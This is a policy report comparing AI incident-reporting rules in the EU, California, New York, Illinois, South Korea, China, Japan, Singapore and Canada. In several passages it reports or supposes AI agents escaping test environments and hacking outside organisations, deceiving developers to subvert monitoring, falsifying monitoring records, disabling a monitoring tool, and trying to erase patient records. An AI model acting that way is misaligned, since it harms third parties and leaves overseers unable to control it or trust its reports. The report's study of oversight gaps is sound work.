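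3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** These can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer also risks a fine if it gives misleading answers to a request for information or refuses access for an evaluation.

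A panel of independent scientists can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which can lead to an evaluation but does not oblige the Office to act. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90*, the alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may draw on information the panel has gathered on its own initiative. The panel has no logs of its own, so it can more easily notice a dangerous capability in published research than a misuse campaign inside one company's service.

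### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's only public use of these powers has been to request information. The first requests went out on 24 August 2026, to more than thirty recipients according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)).

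Other requests concerned two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

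On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It has not publicly done so. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these might open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

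The Act may not cover these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources still thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives this view some support because it mentions serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. But a recital only guides how a law is interpreted and cannot create a duty by itself.

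The companies' case seems strongest for a prototype that nobody outside the laboratory could use, and weaker for a model that is already on sale or that the developer has put to work inside the company. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. If the research exemption prevails, the AI Office may have no right to hear about some of the most serious failures before release.

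### From a death to the final report

Suppose a small company sells an app that gives repair advice to heating engineers. The app uses a frontier model through the developer's API, and the developer has signed the Code. The app is not a high-risk system. On 3 March 2027, an engineer follows the app's instructions for resealing a boiler flue. The model has left out an essential safety check, carbon monoxide leaks into the flat, and a tenant dies.

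The engineer eventually shows the conversation to the app company, which finds the missing step and writes to the developer on 12 April. The incident then proceeds as follows, if the developer uses all the time it has:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 April | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| 22 April | First report to the AI Office, ten days later |
| 20 May and 17 June | Updates at intervals of four weeks |
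| 25 June | The developer has corrected the model's behaviour and the app company has warned its customers, which resolves the incident |
| 24 August | Final report, 60 days after the resolution |

The AI Office first hears of the death after 50 days and receives the full account after 174, yet the developer has met every deadline. Even the starting date is open to dispute, because the Code does not specify whose knowledge counts. If a customer-support worker read the message on 12 April but the safety team saw it only on the 19th, the company might claim that it became "aware" on the 19th.

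The developer may also struggle to explain the cause, because it might have deleted the conversation by April or promised its business customers not to read their content. It would then need the app company's copy. The Code requires a signatory to provide information only to the best of its knowledge, and allows gaps in the report as long as it records what is missing.

If the app company never writes to the developer, the ten-day period does not begin and the developer has not broken the deadline. The engineer might not mention the app, and investigators might examine the flue but not his phone. The app company might discover the error but say nothing for fear of a lawsuit, and Article 73 would not oblige it to report because its product is not high-risk. If the developer kept logs, they would contain a polite question about a boiler and a plausible answer, which a misuse filter would probably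 not flag. A newspaper story about the death would not help unless it mentioned AI.

The AI Office has opened three other channels that might fill this gap. 高 describes a complaint tool for the public, a way for downstream companies to complain about a model's developer, and a channel for whistleblowers. All three are designed for suspected breaches of the rules, and the tenant's family would have no reason to suspect a breach if they did not know that the engineer had used AI. If they did know and complained, the Office could send the developer a request under Article 91, and the developer could search for the app company's traffic on 3 March. Without a complaint, neither the Office nor the developer would have a reason to look at that day's records.

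## What must developers report under American state law?

American state law sets a much higher threshold for reporting than European law does. If the tenant who died after the faulty boiler advice had lived in Sacramento, the model's developer would probably not have had to report the death to any authority. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is aimed at catastrophes and models that escape control. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its structure.

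### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 obliges a "frontier developer" to report any "critical safety incident" that involves one of its frontier models. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The text of the act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
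2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

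- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude most ordinary misuse. Suppose a gang uses a model to break into hospital networks and directs it at every step. Even if the damage passes $1 billion, the clause on cyberattacks does not apply, because the gang was supervising the model. The same goes for a fraudster who has a model write thousands of convincing letters. If the gang had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, California's attorney general might argue that the model had evaded its developer's control, but the clause on evading control seems to be meant for models that act on their own. Among misuses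 directed by people, only help with weapons of mass destruction clearly counts.

It is also unclear how much harm must occur. If a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands but injures twelve, a catastrophic risk has arguably materialised. A developer could argue that the risk materialises only when more than 50 people are hurt.

SB 53 does not require developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The European Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting such a theft.

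Deceiving the developer is the only kind of incident that must be reported even if it causes no harm, so it is the closest the act comes to covering near misses. But the category is narrow. If a technician stops the hospital agent from erasing patient records, the incident is not reportable, because the agent has not deceived its developer. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the break-in is reportable only if the agent also deceived its developer in this way, injured someone or did damage on a catastrophic scale.

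### What a developer must send, and when

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. If someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be the office that collects the ordinary reports.

California's SB 53 specifies only four items for the reporting form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to, so a single paragraph could satisfy the law even if the developer later worked out what went wrong. By contrast, a signatory to the European Code must also describe the chain of events and later submit a root cause analysis.

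The act gives the state office that receives the reports no power to demand usage logs, question engineers or test the model. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer can therefore keep its report brief, but it takes a legal risk if it gives a false account to hide how serious an event was.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, count as "large frontier developers" and must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This may give California information that the EU's research exemption could keep from the AI Office, but the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment. If a model misbehaved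 a week after an assessment that found no problem, California would hear of it only if the event met one of the four definitions.

Large developers risk little money by failing to report an incident. The civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments cut this maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. By comparison, the highest European fine for a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

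Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they fail to do so. A well-funded start-up could spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier model while earning very little. The penalty clause would not apply to it, even though it would be among the companies whose failures the state most needs to know about.

### Who sees the reports

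Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), not to CAISI. They file through a secure portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, that members of the public can also use. Cal OES, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

SB 53 allows Cal OES or the attorney general to pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. CAISI, as a federal body, could receive a report, but the act does not require anyone to send it one, and the Cal OES page describes no arrangement for sharing reports with it. CAISI may therefore test a model without knowing that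 the developer has already reported a serious failure of it to California.

Foreign bodies such as AISI and the AI Office are not on the list of recipients. The sharing clause doesn't mention the summaries on internal use, and the act requires Cal OES to limit access to these to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have made the developers' internal-use assessments public.

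All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Withholding is reasonable for an account of how a model got around its monitoring, since other people might try to reproduce the method. But the exemption also prevents journalists and researchers from obtaining the reports and comparing them with the companies' public statements.

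The public will instead get an annual report with anonymised totals, starting 1 January 2027. Because the threshold for incidents is so high, the totals may be very small. If Cal OES receives two reports in a year, it can hardly describe them in useful detail without revealing which companies were involved. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing happened, developers missed what happened, or the incidents fell just outside the definitions.

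Cal OES must also decide which reports deserve attention first. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count this triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They add that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Triage depends on this information. A two-line notice that a model has disabled a monitoring tool may be the most important report of the month, but an official can't tell this from two lines, and the act provides no way to compel the developer to write more.

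Their study describes SB 53 as an attempt to "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. The act's reporting rules support trust much more than verification. Cal OES may get better at verification with practice, and one member of the study's writing group now works there.

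### New York and Illinois

New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The bill containing that text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists four kinds of incident that match California's almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the computation and revenue thresholds are also the same. The New York law is narrower in that it exempts academic institutions and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

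New York and California differ most in timing. A developer must report to New York within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to support a reasonable belief that it has. Suppose that on the morning of 1 March 2027 a company's engineers find good evidence that a model has been falsifying the records they use to monitor it, and they confirm this on 15 March. The company must report to New York by the morning of 4 March. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from when the company discovered the incident, but it does not say whether discovery means finding good evidence or being sure, so the deadline could be 16 March or 30 March.

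New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services that has several advantages over Cal OES. The office can make rules, and it may be able to use them to require fuller reports. Large developers must pay for its work and file a disclosure statement naming three contacts, one of whom must receive the office's inquiries, so officials know whom to ask when a report lacks detail. The office can also forward incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which would include CAISSI and might include AISI, since the phrase is not limited to American bodies.

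New York's penalties, which also apply only to large developers, are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original version of the act would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the act's core requirements substantially the same as those of California and New York. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Ordinary reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which is also its homeland security office.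 As in California, large developers must also send summaries on internal use, normally every three months.

Only Illinois requires audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and the agency and the attorney general can obtain the report itself on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The White House accord of September 2026 gives no government body such a right.

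These audits could reveal unreported incidents. To check that a company has complied with the reporting duty, an auditor would have to examine events the company decided not to report and its reasons. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors ask for the underlying logs or accept the company's own list of incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
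|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits and published safety frameworks from January 2028 |
| Who must report incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers with models in New York | Frontier developers |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
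| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audits | No | No | Annual, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $3 million per violation |

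The Illinois figure comes from Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, which described the bill before the governor signed it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the failures that can lead to a penalty, including failing to report an incident or to obtain an audit.

A company that operates nationally will have to meet the strictest deadline. Once it has written a report for New York, sending a copy to California takes almost no extra work, so from January 2027 Cal OES may hear of incidents well before California's 15-day deadline.

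### Models below the computation threshold

All of these duties depend on what counts as a frontier model, and many of the most capable models may not qualify. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer get more capability from the same computation.

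Different counting rules do not explain the low figure. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training in which the model is rewarded for good results) or other material modification. Kaplan's figure also includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a Twitter clarification relayed by the forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

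Whether a developer must report an incident with one of these models depends on three provisions of SB 53:

1. The company must be a frontier developer, which means that it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. Anthropic presumably has, since Kaplan wrote of "most" models and not all.
2. The incident must pertain to one of the company's frontier models. Each of the four definitions repeats this condition, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk.
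3. For incidents with other general-purpose models, the act states that it encourages developers to report but does not require it.

If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations gave expert help to someone who killed 60 people with nerve gas, SB 53 would not require its developer to report this to Cal OES. The same company would have to report a similar attack involving a model above the law's compute threshold. The RAISE Act would not require a report on the smaller model either, and unlike SB 53, it does not encourage developers to report such incidents voluntarily. Illinois probably has the same gap, because its act closely follows the other two. The EU's threshold is lower and would cover the smaller model.

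A model can become a frontier model after its release. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model. Six months later, an update adds another 2 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The company must now report incidents that involve the updated version, but not those that involve the original.

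Neither California's act nor New York's addresses distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model might gain much of the larger one's ability from a training run well below 10^26 operations. A state could argue that the computation used to train the larger model counts toward the total, but the definition refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", and a smaller model with newly trained weights is arguably not a modification of the larger one.

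Outsiders also have trouble checking which models are covered. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training computation, wrote in a comment on backslashN's post that he had estimated that the first training run of Anthropic's Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, he thought that several Opus models were probably below 10^26 and that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models were probably above it. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest models are still covered, but many of its others are not. Cal OES would need the company's own records to be sure, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish or submit their computation figures.

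The threshold lets a company work out before training whether the law will apply, and it spares smaller firms well behind the frontier from having to build a reporting system. The legislature wrote into the act that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered. Its recommendations go to the legislature and do not change the definitions by themselves.

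For now, employees may be the better source on smaller models. SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, meaning any broadly trained general-purpose model, with no computing threshold. Employees of a frontier developer who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may therefore report a catastrophic danger from a model of any size to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection. New York's law has no equivalent whistleblower protection, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules.

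### Federal efforts to override the state laws

President Trump's administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI through an executive order that, according to IAPP, relies on Justice Department lawsuits against state AI laws and cuts in federal broadband funding. New York passed the RAISE Act despite the order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it, or make the law too expensive for the state to keep.

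Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, meaning that a valid federal law on the same subject takes its place. A federal duty to report incidents to CAISSI would give the institute information that it can now get only from a willing developer or a state. But if Congress barred states from regulating frontier models without creating such a duty, California would lose its reports and CAISSI would get no new information.

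The states have also prepared for a federal reporting rule that does not preempt their laws. Cal OES may designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, and developers can then comply with the federal rule instead. That rule need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports if it designates one. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time. In Illinois, the agency must designate equivalent federal rules, which can replace the requirements for audits and risk mitigation as well as for incident reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

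SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company that supplied a model to the Department of War under a contract prohibiting any disclosure of failures could argue that it did not have to report an incident during that work to California. Cal OES would struggle to contest this if the contract was classified, and might not know that there had been an incident.

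## What can governments in Asia and Canada learn about deployed models?

Chinese law requires AI companies to report some events to the government after release. South Korean law requires developers of certain very large models to submit the results of their safety work, and in August 2026 the science ministry was consulting on requiring them to report incidents as well. Japan can investigate harm but cannot punish a company for refusing to help. Singapore and Canada rely mainly on cooperation and on older laws about personal data.

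### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Its safety duties for frontier AI resemble EU duties that had applied since August 2025, though officials called the Korean duties a world first, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

These duties are in Article 32. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, described them in comments to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article covers an AI only if it meets all of these conditions:

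- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could do serious, large-scale harm to people's lives, bodily safety or basic rights.

The company must identify and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The computation threshold is the same as California's, so most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below it.

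The ministry proposed deadlines for incident reports in a draft notice that was open for comment in August 2026. A company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, describe its initial response within seven days of that first report, and send a final report within 15 days of the first. The final report would have to cover the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence. An earlier draft from September 2025 allowed seven days after a serious incident, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

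The proposed deadlines are much shorter than Europe's. If the developer in the boiler case learned of the tenant's death on 12 April and its model met the three conditions, the developer would have to notify the ministry by 13 April and submit the final report by 28 April. Under the European Code, the final report could arrive as late as 24 August.

The draft defines an incident as a case in which a risk "is actually realized", or serious harm to public safety arises, because of a malfunction or a similar cause. This leaves out near misses and may also leave out much misuse, since a model that writes a convincing fraudulent letter on request has not malfunctioned. The definition is otherwise broad and covers harm to fundamental rights, which, as BSA points out, include privacy, equality and property under the South Korean constitution.

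BSA fears that companies would flood the ministry with trivial reports, or assess fewer risks to have less to report. It wants the 24 hours to start only when a company has confirmed an incident. That would reduce false alarms, but a company could delay its first report by investigating for longer. The European Code avoids this by starting the reporting period when a company reasonably suspects an incident.

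BSA's objection about modified models is more persuasive. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a Korean company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The total passes the threshold, so if the other conditions are met, the Korean company takes on all the duties and the original developer has none. But the Korean company may know nothing about the original training data or test results, and could struggle to explain any failure.

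Article 40 of the Act also allows the ministry to order a company to hand over material, and to send officials to its premises, when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, which would hardly deter a frontier developer. Fines are also on hold, because the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. The duties still apply. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend them.

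The country's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, has none of these powers. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea that the institute cannot approve or stop a release, and that companies do not let it test a model simply on request (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). Kim hopes to secure access through diplomacy and legislation. He also wants logs of what an AI agent was told to do and what it did, because without them investigators cannot tell a bad instruction from a bad decision by the model.

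The same minister enforces the Act and runs the institute, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The institute should therefore see incident reports more easily than CAISSI can, since CAISSI depends on a state choosing to forward them. The reports would go to the ministry, and the draft's requirements, as BSA describes them, do not include publishing them.

The institute is also building sources of information that do not depend on developers. On 12 November, it and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous cases. The institute checks these reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. It also plans a public portal that will give people information or refer them to the responsible agency, and this could open as early as the start of 2027. Kim told 김 that people who never use AI can be harmed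 when an agent carries out a task for somebody else. The portal could reach these people if they realise that AI was involved.

### China

China's main regulator for deployed models is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online content. Its powers over AI services come largely from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and have no computation threshold.

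A company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under separate rules on recommendation algorithms, it must file the registration within ten working days of launching the service. In practice, the authorities expect companies to complete the generative AI registration before launching a public chatbot. The CAC publishes lists of registered services, so outsiders can at least see which ones the state has approved.

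Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must warn the customer or restrict or end the service, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. It must also report illegal content that it finds. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires this after release. A provider that catches a gang writing fraudulent messages would have to tell the government even if nobody had yet lost money. The article sets no deadline and applies only to misuse that the provider has discovered.

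Article 19 lets the authorities inspect a service. The provider must explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and give the inspectors technical and data support. On paper, this gives the CAC far more access than AISI has. But Chinese law also treats much political speech as illegal content, so a report under Article 14 may concern a dissident rather than a fraudster. The number of these reports would therefore be a poor measure of how dangerous the models are.

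A second set of rules, the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers incidents that damage networks, data or the services that run on them, whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or human error. Operators must report those that reach the "relatively major" level, for instance because they cause direct losses of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or leak the personal data of at least a million people. The main deadlines are:

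| Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour |
| Central Communist Party and government bodies | 2 hours |
| Other network operators | 4 hours |

A fuller account is due within 30 days of the end of the response.

These rules are not specific to AI. If an AI agent wipes a retailer's database and causes a loss of 6 million yuan, the retailer must report it, whichever company made the model, so the CAC could learn of a failure that the developer never noticed. However, the retailer might record the cause as a software fault without naming the model. The boiler death would not count because no network was damaged.

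China also has research bodies that resemble the Western institutes, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and an association of research organisations formed in February 2025. They study and test models, but the CAC and other authorities hold the power to demand information. The incident reports are not public. The Interim Measures do not cover services unavailable to the public in China, so the CAC would not normally receive reports under them about a Chinese open-weight model running on a server in Brazil.

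### Japan

Japan's AI law, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technology, came fully into force in September 2025. Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which improper use or development of AI has infringed people's rights or interests. Based on its findings, the government can give companies guidance and advice and inform the public.

Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. An official investigating a wave of fake intimate images could ask a developer how many requests its filters had missed. If the developer declined, the official could criticise it publicly or use another law, such as the one on personal data. The Act doesn't require anyone to report incidents, so an investigation will usually begin with a complaint or a news story.

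Japan's government set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute publishes guides to evaluating models and to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but it has no investigative powers of its own. *AI View* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, noted in September that Japan had adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI. A code can encourage openness, but it does not add penalties to the Act.

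### Singapore and Canada

Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre does research and testing but cannot demand a company's records. The government's framework for generative AI, published the same year, recommends but does not require that companies report incidents.

Companies in Singapore must report a data breach to the Personal Data Protection Commission if it affects at least 500 people or is likely to cause significant harm. They have three days to report it after judging that it meets either condition. The commission can demand documents and publishes many of its decisions. A company would have to report a breach if its chatbot revealed 600 customers' medical questions to strangers, but the data law would not apply if the chatbot gave those customers dangerous medical advice.

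Canada's position is similar. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to carry out research, with no power to compel developers. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament, would have required companies to notify a minister when a high-impact system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. This would have covered some near misses, but the bill lapsed in January 2025.

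Canada's federal privacy law requires companies to report a breach of personal data "as soon as feasible" if it creates a real risk of significant harm. The privacy commissioner, who opened an investigation into ChatGPT in 2023, can also compel evidence and publish findings. These powers can reveal what happened to people's data, but they would be little help in discovering that a model had assisted a hacker.

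### The international network of institutes

The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada belong to an international network with those of Britain, the United States and several other members. China is not a member. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later. Members compare test methods and run joint exercises, in which several institutes give the same tasks to a model and check whether their results agree.

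These exercises have uncovered practical problems, such as results that change with the language of the test. Kim told 김 that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a foreign score may mislead a Korean regulator. His institute has also worked with a Singaporean institute on testing agents.

The network has announced no channel for incident data, and Kim's proposals suggest that either none exists or the existing one works poorly. In November 2026, two years after the network's first meeting, he was still calling for a procedure for South Korea to receive information about incidents abroad that harm South Korean users. Most members could contribute little to such a channel anyway, because they have no right to the developers' logs.

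Few countries have much information to share about deployed models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. It found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in the exchange of risk information between countries. Because the assessment relied on public information, it would not have counted a confidential arrangement between two security agencies.

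### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, agreed on their own channel during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, which announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The statements are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI".

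Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said the US-China channel should let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has disclosed who would staff the channel, what counts as serious or what should follow an alert. By 17 November, they had not announced a date for the talks due that month.

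Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was a deliberate attack, and a prompt call could explain that it wasn't. But Washington can only pass on what it knows. No federal law requires the developer to report the escape, so the Treasury might depend on a call from the company or a report forwarded by California or New York. China's government would probably hear first from the power company, which would have one hour to report the incident if it was serious enough.

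The channel may also be fragile. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that an earlier dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed. Days after the new agreement, Trump said of cooperating with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

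### The five countries compared

| Country | Who watches deployed models | Can they demand information? | Must companies report incidents? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Science ministry; the institute tests models | Ministry yes, institute no | Results of safety measures, above 10^26 operations; 24-hour incident reports in the August 2026 draft | Incident reports would go to the ministry, with no publication duty described |
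| China | CAC and other authorities | Yes | Yes: discovered misuse, with no set deadline; larger network incidents within 1 to 4 hours | Lists of registered services, but not incident reports |
| Japan | Central government; the institute writes test guides | It can ask, without penalties under the AI law | Not under the AI law | Findings, if the government chooses |
| Singapore | Institute for testing; data protection commission for breaches | Institute no, commission yes | Only personal data breaches, within 3 days | Many of the commission's decisions |
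| Canada | Institute for research; privacy commissioner for breaches | Institute no, commissioner yes | Only personal data breaches, "as soon as feasible" | Findings the commissioner publishes |

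## Who holds the records of misuse, and how much of them reaches governments?

Chinese law requires providers to report illegal use they discover. In most other countries, a developer that catches a customer using its model to write fraudulent letters can close the account without telling anyone. The developer's records may be the only evidence of the misuse, and it often deletes them within weeks.

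### From an alert to a ban or a police referral

Large developers screen their traffic in layers, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise harmful content, check requests and answers as they pass. Slower classifiers then look more closely at whatever the first ones flagged. Other software periodically searches stored logs for problems the instant checks missed.

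Comparing accounts can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Anthropic staff, describes a large group of accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, found that somebody was coordinating the accounts, and removed them all.

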